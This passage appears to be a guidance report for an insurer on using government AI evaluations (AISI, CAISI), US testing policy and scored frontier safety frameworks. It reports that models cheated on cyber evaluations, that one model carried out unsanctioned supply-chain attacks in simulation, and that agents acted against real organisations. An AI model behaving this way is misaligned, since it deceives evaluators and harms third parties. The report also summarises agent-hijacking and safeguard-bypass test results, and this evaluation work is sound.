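The other test, "The Last Ones", was a cyber range, a simulated network that the model tries to attack from start to finish. The network has about 20 computers, and the full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. With a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, K3 step 17 and the leading US models step 28.5.

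K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so the other nine ended around step 15 on average. The two most successful models had completed it six and seven times out of ten. With one success in ten, K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone tells it to and gives it initial access. They also list how the test range is easier than a real network. It has no defenders or defensive tools, the model is not penalized for setting off alerts, and the designers built in a route for the attack.

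The comparison with US models compares only capabilities, because the testers turned off the system-level safeguards that surround the public versions of the US models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The gap in what an ordinary user could get from each model may therefore be smaller than the gap in scores, or even reversed.

A company that plans to build on K3 could use the safeguard finding under Measure 2.7 and the whole assessment under Manage 3.2. Even if the insurer never uses K3, criminals could use it to attack the insurer's network. That risk belongs in the insurer's ordinary security planning, because it exists whether or not the network contains any AI.

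### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the point scale

CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

To combine them, CAISI uses an approach based on item response theory, which comes from educational testing. The approach treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, and relates ability to difficulty with the same log-odds equation that NIST's statisticians use. CAISI expresses ability in points, and each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task.

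Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1, and tripling those odds gives 3 to 1, or a 75% chance. The same 200 points change the chance of success less on tasks that are very easy or very hard for the weaker model.

| Weaker model's chance | Its odds | Tripled odds | Chance for a model 200 points ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
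| 50% | 1 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 27 to 1 | 96% |

In later reports CAISI says that 400 points multiply the odds by ten. This is practically the same scale, since tripling twice gives nine.

V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each plus or minus 28. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4 Pro's, so GPT-5.5 would have a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

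The scale has no threshold at which a model becomes dangerous. A lag in months is also harder to interpret than a gap in points, because an eight-month lag would mean twice as large a gap if American progress became twice as fast.

The size of the gap also depends heavily on the benchmark. On six public tests of coding, science and mathematics, V4 Pro was at most seven percentage points behind GPT-5.5. On the other three it was far behind:

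| Benchmark | What the model does | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solves difficult capture-the-flag challenges | 71% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewrites software tools in another programming language | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Solves abstract reasoning puzzles | 79% | 46% |

CAISI kept PortBench private, and the puzzles in this ARC-AGI-2 set have had only limited exposure. V4 Pro may have done worse on them because its training data included material from the public tests. Another possible reason is that some public tests have become too easy to separate strong models. On the three mathematics tests, for example, V4 Pro scored 96 or 97% and GPT-5.5 between 96 and 100%. V4 Pro's score on CTF-Archive-Diamond is an estimate from a subset of the challenges.

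In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matches models only about two months old. CAISI and DeepSeek disagree mostly because they chose different tests. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on the GPQA-Diamond science questions, which makes a faulty set-up less likely. CAISI also committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, while DeepSeek decided which benchmarks to report for its own model.

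This is the best published example of why Measure 1.3 matters. The developer's figures would lead a buyer to place V4 Pro much closer to the leading models than CAISI's would. CAISI has its own interests as a US government agency assessing a Chinese competitor, but its advance commitment left it less room to choose flattering comparisons.

### Two institutes test GLM-5.2

Z.ai, a Chinese company formerly called Zhipu AI, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. AISI and CAISI each tested it, so readers can compare the two governments' results for the same model.

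CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and that its cyber capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of the later Opus 4.7 and that of Opus 4.8. On PortBench, however, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, while Opus 4.6 had scored 60% in CAISI's earlier tests.

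AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports results on 70 narrow cyber tasks. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight need at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed much like Opus 4.6, which puts it four months behind the best closed models, whose weights their developers keep private.

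The agreement is reassuring because the institutes used different tasks and budgets. AISI's cyber range, "The Last Ones", also showed a weakness that the narrow tasks had missed. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled and finished about as far along as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan.

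AISI reports that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro trail the best closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models through most of 2025. That estimate is somewhat generous for V4 Pro. It matched a leading model released five months earlier on the narrow tasks, but on the cyber range it performed worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best cyber models even when it was released. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks.

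The safeguard tests in CAISI's report are more useful to the insurer than either cyber comparison. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but it refused none of ten exploit-building tasks without an openly malicious purpose. A company that tested only openly malicious requests would greatly overestimate the safeguards.

CAISI also tested for agent hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a document. The claims assistant routinely reads documents from strangers, so this is one of its most obvious weak points. None of 31 publicly available attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. Attacks that CAISI's automated system tailored to each model were more successful. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than other open-weight models did, but fewer than the closed US models.

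The insurer could file this under Measure 2.7 when comparing models. It would still need to test the assistant itself, because CAISI used a simulated office with four malicious tasks that may not resemble a fraudulent insurance claim.

CAISI (2026) released its findings on 17 July, one day after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Kimi K3 then outperformed GLM-5.2 on the cyber tests, and by September the lead had changed again. Measure 1.3 calls for independent assessors to take part in *regular* assessments, and an institute that tests a model once at release doesn't provide that.

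### Closed models and the Trends Report

A company that uses an American model will find less about it in CAISI's publications. The named models that CAISI has evaluated in its public reports since the autumn of 2025 are Chinese, including Kimi K2 Thinking, a predecessor of K3, and several DeepSeek models. American models mostly appear as comparisons. For example, in the GLM-5.2 report, Anthropic's Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by 57% to 41% on ExploitBench, while GPT-5.5 did slightly better on the capture-the-flag tasks, by a margin that could be chance.

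AISI has published more about closed models. In April 2026 it tested Mythos Preview and found a significant improvement on multi-step attack simulations. It then found that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of those simulations. AISI counts these two models' results among the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing. In July it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which complicates using any of these scores as they stand.

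In AISI's September 2026 test, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people go on to use. AISI ran the test after agents in one of its own cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations. For a company that lets an agent change code, a finding like this bears more directly on Measure 2.6, which covers safety, than a capability score does, because it shows what a model may do when nobody has asked it to attack anything.

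Developers also publish tests of other companies' models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic staff, reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in 64 to 100% of simulated tests, and that the same attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing product, so its assessment isn't independent in the way a government test is. CAISI had assessed GLM-5.3 twelve days earlier and ranked it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model, which supports Anthropic's account of the model's capabilities but not the safeguard percentages.

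AISI's broadest publication is still the Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, and its list of posts shows no second edition up to late October 2026. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had evaluated more than 30 models when the report came out and shared its results mainly with governments and AI companies. The public has therefore seen only part of the evidence.

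A report on trends is more useful under Measure 3.1, which covers identifying and tracking existing and emerging risks, than for judging whether a particular model is suitable, which it can't show. If AISI finds that models are getting better at a task the insurer had assumed they couldn't do, the insurer has a reason to reopen that entry in its risk record. The report's cyber figures are now a year old, so the direction of each trend is more informative than the level.

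### Using a report that leaves things out

Even detailed government reports omit something a customer would like to know. How much that matters depends on what is missing.

| Missing detail | What a reader can still use | What a reader can't conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Comparisons between models that the same testers ran in the same way | That a score from another laboratory is higher or lower |
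| Tasks | The domain and the stated level of difficulty | That the test resembles the reader's own use |
| Threshold | A measurement to compare with the reader's own limit | That the model passed or failed |
| Model name | A general warning about models of that kind | That one supplier is safer than another |

GLM-5.2's scores on ExploitBench show why configuration matters. CAISI's own report gives 21%, and the joint assessment two weeks later gives 24%. Neither document explains the difference. It is small, and K3's 32% is well above both scores. But a company that recorded both might think the model had improved when it had not changed.

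CAISI's GLM-5.2 report discloses much more than most. CAISI ran the model on its own servers, in the compressed version that Z.ai appears to offer its users, and says which safeguards were on for each test. It also discloses that the mathematics tests used a special prompt from Z.ai, and that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. As CAISI warns, a company that uses the model through Z.ai's own service should expect some differences, especially in security and safeguards.

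Disclosure doesn't make two reports comparable, however. CAISI limits some tests to one million "weighted tokens". Each token the model writes counts as 1, each distinct token it reads adds 0.23, and every token it reads, including repeats, adds another 0.02. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 20 million, of which 1 million are distinct. The weighted total is 200,000 + 230,000 + 400,000, or 830,000, which is within the limit. A plain count would be 20.2 million. CAISI's limit of one million could therefore easily allow more than AISI's 2.5 million.

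None of the reports on K3, V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 sets a limit for users, so the insurer should set its own before reading the results. For example, it might rule out any model that publicly known hijacking attacks can take over. Given CAISI's test results, GLM-5.2 would then move on to the next stage, where the insurer tries its own attacks on the assistant.

Results for unnamed models are the hardest to use. Raconteur reports that AISI tested 22 anonymous models, and that about 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards produced more than 62,000 harmful results, or about one in every 29 attempts. Every model was vulnerable. The insurer can reasonably assume that its own supplier's safeguards will sometimes fail and plan other controls under Manage 1.3, but it can't use the results to choose among suppliers because the models are unnamed.

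These tests also do not show how much a model helps a person who already has other tools. NIST's draft guide to measuring this is open for comment until 22 February 2027 and may eventually lead to more published studies.

### Whether the institutes should use the same methods

According to Raconteur, OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly objected that AISI and CAISI don't use standardised methods. Raconteur quotes neither company and doesn't say where they objected, so its report is weak evidence of what they want. They might be asking for identical tests, a common format for results, or fewer duplicate requests.

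The institutes' own reports are better evidence of the problem. CAISI says its scores on SWE-bench Verified, the software engineering benchmark, tend to be lower than other evaluators', which it thinks is probably due to differences in prompts, agent software and token budgets. A developer could therefore get two official scores for the same model on the same public benchmark and have to explain the difference to its customers.

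The two institutes' cost comparisons can differ even more. AISI found that V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on tasks that both models always solved. CAISI found that V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini, depending on the benchmark. These findings can both be right because AISI compared V4 Pro with a large, expensive model and CAISI compared it with a small, cheap one. But a buyer who saw only one comparison would get a very different idea of how much V4 Pro saves than a buyer who saw only the other.

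It still makes sense to let the institutes choose different tasks. Both found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, and their agreement was more convincing than if they had run the same benchmark, because a flaw in one set of tasks probably wouldn't have affected the other. A single public standard could also miss differences between models. If every evaluator had used only the six public tests on which V4 Pro came close to GPT-5.5, nobody would have seen the large gaps on the other three tests.

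The objection is much stronger for reporting. AISI and CAISI could state their budgets in the same unit, list which safeguards were on, and explain why a score has changed since the last report, without revealing any private tasks. They could also run a few shared tests alongside their own, as they did for Kimi K3, to give readers at least one direct comparison. That would remove most of the confusion for customers and keep the independent checks that make the results worth having.

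## Who gets to test models, and when

AISI and CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without Z.ai's permission because Z.ai had published the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private. A government needs the developer's cooperation to test one of these models before release or with its safeguards off. Neither Britain nor the United States has a national law that requires developers to cooperate. An organisation that hopes to include such a test in its AI RMF records therefore depends on voluntary arrangements between governments and developers, which changed several times in 2026.

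### Access by agreement

Leading developers have voluntarily let AISI test their models before release, as Stan notes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). A developer can therefore choose which models AISI tests, how early and in what form. If a supplier tells the insurer only that "AISI tested this model before release", the insurer doesn't know whether the testers had two days with the public version or a month with the safeguards off.

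In April 2024, Britain and the United States signed a memorandum under which their AI safety institutes planned to align their scientific methods, run at least one joint test on a publicly available model and explore staff exchanges. The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 followed later that year. But the memorandum is between governments and doesn't oblige any developer to hand over a model, so it could not guarantee the UK institute's access if a developer or the US government changed its mind.

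The American institute, now CAISI, made its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, these agreements include evaluations before deployment and other research. Developers can give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards, and evaluators can run tests in classified settings.

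Classified testing lets evaluators use secret knowledge, for example of how a hostile state breaks into networks, but they can't publish the tasks and may not be able to publish the results. For the five developers, such a test can still count as independent assessment under Measure 1.3, although their customers may never learn the results.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack, which helps to explain why security agencies have the main role in it. The official text is the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 describes a process that works roughly like this:

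1. Government agencies build a classified set of benchmarks for advanced cyber capabilities and choose a threshold.
2. A developer asks the government whether a model under development crosses the threshold. If it does, it becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer work together to choose the partners who get early access.

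| Task | Who is in charge | Whom they consult |
|---|---|---|
| Building the benchmarks and designing the voluntary framework | The Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), for the Department of War; the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), for Homeland Security | The National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, and NIST, for the Commerce Department |
| Making the "covered frontier model" determination | The director of the NSA | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA and other defence officials |

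NIST has only a consulting role, which was added late. A May draft left the Commerce Secretary out of the consultations, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note from the lobbying firm BGR. The draft also allowed up to 90 days of government access, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14 days.

The order is somewhat unclear about the NSA's role. The agencies are to determine the threshold for designating a model, and the NSA's director makes "such a determination". That could mean choosing the threshold, deciding whether a particular model crosses it, or both.

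Only a model's cyber capabilities determine whether it is a covered frontier model, so one that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a pathogen would not qualify. Taking part is voluntary, and Trump's order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for new models. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) still advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days.

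The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to trusted partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April. The US government could have it from 30 January. If AISI received it along with the trusted partners, it would have 31 days before the public release. Under the timings AISI planned in 2024, a light test and a standard one together take two to four weeks, so there would be time for both, but perhaps not for full red teaming. If the developer skipped the partner stage, AISI would get the model on the same day as the public.

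### The unpublished framework

The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to finish the benchmarks and the framework. On 3 August a White House official said the administration had settled the details, as Rozen reports in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026). The official did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report the results. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) also reports confirmation that the framework existed, but does not describe its contents.

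After a meeting with technology companies the next day, three unnamed people told Politico that the framework would not apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). If they are right, the secret process covers the closed American models about which CAISI already publishes least, and leaves out models like GLM-5.2, which anyone can test.

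CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the framework as of 10 September. A non-profit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued for related documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. But in late October the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security, declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

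Without the text, it is hard to judge how voluntary the framework is in practice. In July two unnamed sources told CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies could have the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. The administration had also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. In the same report, which ChinaTechNews.com reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases. Both accounts could be accurate, because a government that buys AI and regulates exports doesn't need formal power to approve releases for a developer to take its requests seriously.

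### What CAISI still publishes

According to *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026), the White House cited national security in telling CAISI to stop releasing public reports on advanced models. Testing would continue, but the results would go through internal government channels. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials about such reports, in a letter his office released on 30 June 2026 (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In the letter (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026), he cites a Wall Street Journal article of 9 June and praises CAISI for showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones.

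CAISI has since published its evaluations of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, so a complete ban on publishing either never took effect or did not last.

A narrower restriction would fit the record better. All three models are Chinese. CAISI has agreements with five American developers that provide for testing before release, yet it has published no separate report on any of their models since June. That doesn't prove anyone forbade such reports, because CAISI was already concentrating on Chinese models before June. Either way, customers of those five developers have no separate CAISI report from that period to consult.

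### The request for American tests first

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to Stan, a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Kelly notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) that the companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before the Politico story.

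Anthropic seems to have complied. It had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI, and it announced that only a set of US organisations could use the model. It also said it was working with the US government to widen access to domestic and international partners as quickly as possible.

US officials explained that they wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, which Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reports. A senior official added that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

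The security argument has some force. If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, everyone who receives it early is another possible source of a leak, and the US government has good reason to repair its own systems first. But Britain uses much of the same software, so a delay gives British defenders less time. As for the claim of an established policy, Executive Order 14409 doesn't mention foreign governments, and outsiders can't check whether the unpublished framework does.

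Henry de Zoete, director of Britain's AISI, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied Washington behind the scenes. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that AISI could again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The British government was also preparing changes to a cyber security bill that would tighten the rules on how operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related breaches, but Butcher mentions no duty on developers to let AISI test their models.

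Butcher calls the September decision an order, while Politico calls it a request. The difference matters legally, but AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 in either case.

In December 2026 the position still rests on those October reports. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story based on the Telegraph's, reports that American developers may give AISI early access "without running afoul of" the administration. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to Reuters when it published. Even if the Telegraph is right, the developers have regained permission to share their models but taken on no duty to do so, and Washington could make the same request again.

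### Secret tests and public criteria

Keeping test tasks secret stops developers from training their models on them. AISI keeps details of its methods confidential for the same reason. Secrecy also helps because attackers might learn something from some tasks.

Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) makes the strongest published criticism of the American process. Liu reads the order as making the NSA's director responsible for both setting the standard and deciding which models meet it, and objects that no outsider has the standing to catch mistakes. The order also contains no criteria for trusted partners, so a hospital or utility company that wants early access cannot tell whether it qualifies.

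Mistakes are likely enough to worry about. Outside researchers could find the faulty tasks in τ-bench because those tasks were public, but a classified benchmark could contain just as many faults. The order provides some protection, since the NSA has to consult other agencies and the government can share its assessments with developers "as appropriate". However, a developer would have reason to complain only if its model wrongly crossed the threshold, not if it wrongly stayed below it.

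Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings, suitable staff and government contracts, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Security agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and CISA.

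The research centres would be more independent of developers than of the government. The Defense Department pays for much of their work, and the NSA is part of that department, so an assessor might hesitate to tell an important client that its benchmark was faulty. The centres could still find a broken task or a badly chosen threshold, which outsiders cannot do now.

It helps to consider separately the things that the government might publish:

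| Item | Reason to keep it secret | What outsiders could do if they had it |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | Developers could train on them, and attackers could learn from them | Find faulty tasks |
| Threshold | A developer could aim just below it | Check whether similar models get similar treatment |
| Results for a named model | Attackers could learn which model suits their purpose | Compare suppliers |
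| Criteria for trusted partners | Very little | See whether they qualify, and challenge a refusal |

The case for secrecy is convincing for the tasks but weak for the partner criteria. Liu asks that only the criteria be published, and her assessors could examine the tasks without making them public, so both proposals are compatible with the administration's security concerns. But neither would give the insurer a test result to file, because the benchmark results would stay classified.

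The hardest decision is whether to publish test results. An exact account of which attacks a model can carry out might help criminals, but AISI and CAISI have published overall cyber scores for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, models that criminals can download. Publishing a similar score for a closed model seems no more dangerous, since a closed model has safeguards and a company watching for misuse.

### Planning for a missing test

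If the insurer adopted new models only after AISI had tested them, that policy could have blocked an upgrade in September 2026 to a model on general sale, such as Claude Opus 5.5, for reasons unrelated to the model. The policy would have made no difference for Mythos 5.1, which a British insurer could not have bought anyway.

Even with access restored, an insurer may never see the results of a full pre-release evaluation, because AISI publishes only part of what it finds.

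The AI RMF does not require a government test, since other independent assessors also count under Measure 1.3. A safer policy would treat a published AISI report as useful extra evidence and name a substitute in advance, such as the insurer's own tests of the claims assistant, run with AISI's free Inspect software. Those tests wouldn't measure what a determined attacker could get from the model with its safeguards off, so the insurer should record that gap under Measure 1.1, where it lists the risks it cannot measure.

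If the insurer prefers to wait, it can stay on the older model that AISI tested for as long as the supplier offers it. It should set a date to revisit the decision, because an old model has its own security problems and the report may never appear. Alternatively, it could adopt the new model with tighter limits, such as requiring a claims handler to approve every payment, until more evidence arrives.

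The insurer can ask its supplier which government bodies had access to the model, for how long, and with which safeguards switched on. A supplier under a confidentiality agreement may decline to answer. The entry under Manage 3.2 should then read "not known" rather than "no problems found", because the insurer has not seen any results.

The same caution applies if a supplier says that its model is not a "covered frontier model". The threshold is secret and concerns only cyber capabilities, and a developer that never asked for an assessment could truthfully say the same. A model that does receive the designation may still be suitable for handling claims, but it is probably good at hacking, which gives the insurer a reason to restrict what the assistant can connect to.

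Private auditors may soon provide another source of evidence. In September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). On 3 December the signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The accord isn't binding, and an auditor hired by the developer is less independent than a government institute. Before relying on an audit in place of an AISI test, the insurer would need to know whether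 the auditor tested the model or only reviewed the company's procedures.

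## What organisations publish and report about their own practice

Until outside audits are available, the insurer can learn about its supplier's risk management mostly from the supplier. Leading developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which are their policies for handling severe risks from their most capable models. They also publish system cards, which describe a particular model and how the developer tested it. Either document can mention NIST or AISI, but the insurer can learn little from a mention alone.

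A developer's promise to test the cyber skills of every new model before release is evidence of its stated policy. Dated test logs for each release would be evidence that it keeps the promise. Evidence that the testing reduces harm is harder to get, because the developer might have to show that a bad result led it to add a safeguard and that the safeguard then stopped real attacks. The changes that OpenAI and Anthropic made after the government safeguard tests of 2025 show that an outside finding can affect what a developer does, but they don't show how many attacks were prevented.

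### Twelve frameworks scored

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, a group of AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), researchers at SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks published by then. Six companies had made the promise but not published a framework, including Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.2. DeepSeek had neither made the promise nor published a framework. Anyone building on a model from these seven companies at that time had no company framework to read, even if a government had published information about the model.

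The researchers drew 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and grouped them into four equally weighted areas.

| Area | What a framework should contain | Median score | Highest score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | Known risks, a search for unknown ones, and models of how harm would come about | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
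| Analysing risks | A risk tolerance, and measurable thresholds based on it | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks | Security, safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | Who decides, who checks the decision, and what the public learns | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |

The criteria for analysing risks come closest to the AI RMF's comparison of residual risk with risk tolerance. SaferAI's researchers want a developer to pair each measure of danger with a measure of protection. For example, a developer could promise that once a model completes half of a set of expert cyber tasks, its safeguards will withstand 100 hours of attempts by specialists to get past them. If the safeguards fall short, the developer should pause development or deployment until they improve. The developer should also explain why these two figures keep the residual risk within its tolerance.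 NIST asks for the same comparison under Measure 2.6 but doesn't ask for paired measures, specific figures or a promise to pause.

Each framework received a score from 0 to 100% on each criterion. A score of 0 meant that the developer did not mention the subject, 25% that it gave limited information, and 50% that it gave a decent amount but left important gaps. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher initially scored three areas and another scored governance, then two more reviewed all 780 scores for consistency. They published their reasons and the supporting quotations, so readers can check any score they disagree with.

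| Developer | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Microsoft, Amazon | 18% |
| xAI, NVIDIA | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

These marks are very low, but the researchers deliberately set a demanding standard, based on industries that have had decades to develop their methods. A more useful comparison is with what other AI developers already promise. A framework that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54%, three times the median of 18%. Even 54% may slightly overstate what is achievable, because picking the best of twelve judgements on each criterion also picks up any generous scoring, much as reporting the best of many prompts inflates a benchmark score.

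Small differences between companies' scores mean very little. If a reviewer moved one criterion of average weight from 25% to 50%, the overall score would rise by about 0.4 points. Three such changes would put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic. G42's third place also calls for some caution, because the researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

### What the frameworks leave out

All twelve developers scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Their thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. Defining a risk tolerance is the outcome in Map 1.5 of the AI RMF, and the rest of the comparison in the AI RMF depends on it. A customer could therefore be unable to work out how much risk a developer accepts, even if the developer cites NIST throughout its own framework.

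The developers scored even lower on discovering unknown risks, with none above 10%. Most of them watch two to four kinds of danger, such as cyber-attacks, weapons and loss of control over a model, but none commits to a process for discovering others. Under NIST's Measure 3.1, an organisation should track unanticipated risks, among others. SaferAI's researchers also found that no developer publishes probability or severity scores for its risk models, although an organisation following Map 5.1 would record both.

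Some frameworks are much more concrete than others. Meta describes specific ways a catastrophe could happen, including one in which AI automates an entire attack on a fully patched company network. It also lists abilities that would make the attack possible, so an evaluator can work out what to test. Cohere excludes radiological and nuclear risks and self-replicating AI because it considers the research on their likelihood immature. Stating this reason is close to what NIST recommends in Measure 1.1, where organisations document the risks they will not or cannot measure, although critics may think it is a poor reason to exclude a severe risk. Most of the other developers exclude certain risks without explaining why.

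Developers could improve most easily on governance, because good examples already exist. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero, although Anthropic scored 75%. Many frameworks are unclear about who makes the final decision or can veto a release, so it is hard for the insurer to know what would happen after a worrying AISI result, even if the developer promises in its framework to consider outside evidence.

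Some promises also became weaker between versions without a clear explanation. xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 dropped. Its Grok 4 model, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

### Promises and practice

SaferAI scored only the frameworks, not system cards, research papers or internal practice, so its scores measure what companies promise, which may differ from what they do. For instance, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite promising in its framework to share evaluation results. A developer might also do more than it promises, perhaps because its lawyers prefer short documents.

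The choice of evidence can change the ranking considerably. In SaferAI's study, Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments on risk modelling and on monitoring after release, whereas Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary wording. AI Lab Watch, a website that rates developers, also considers evidence beyond the frameworks, and gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. Both ratings could be accurate for what they cover, but a buyer would form a very different view of the two companies depending on which one they saw.

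A high score also doesn't guarantee that the promised practice is good. A developer could set a capability threshold so high that a dangerous model would stay below it, and still score well for having a threshold. The researchers suggest that bringing every framework up to the level of the best existing practices could improve safety substantially. They say this assumes that better frameworks are associated with lower risk, which is plausible but which they did not test.

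The scores are also out of date. Anthropic's is based on version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the company released version 3 in February 2026. Before relying on a score, the insurer should check whether the passage behind it is still in the current framework. The detailed comments are more useful for this than the totals. An insurer worried about misuse after release can read the criteria on monitoring and ignore the ranking.

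### State laws and outside standards

Some US states have made these documents, or the use of a recognised framework, matter legally.

| Law | What it has to do with outside standards | NIST document it names | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer describes how it approaches them | None | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | The developer describes "in detail" how it handles them | None | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
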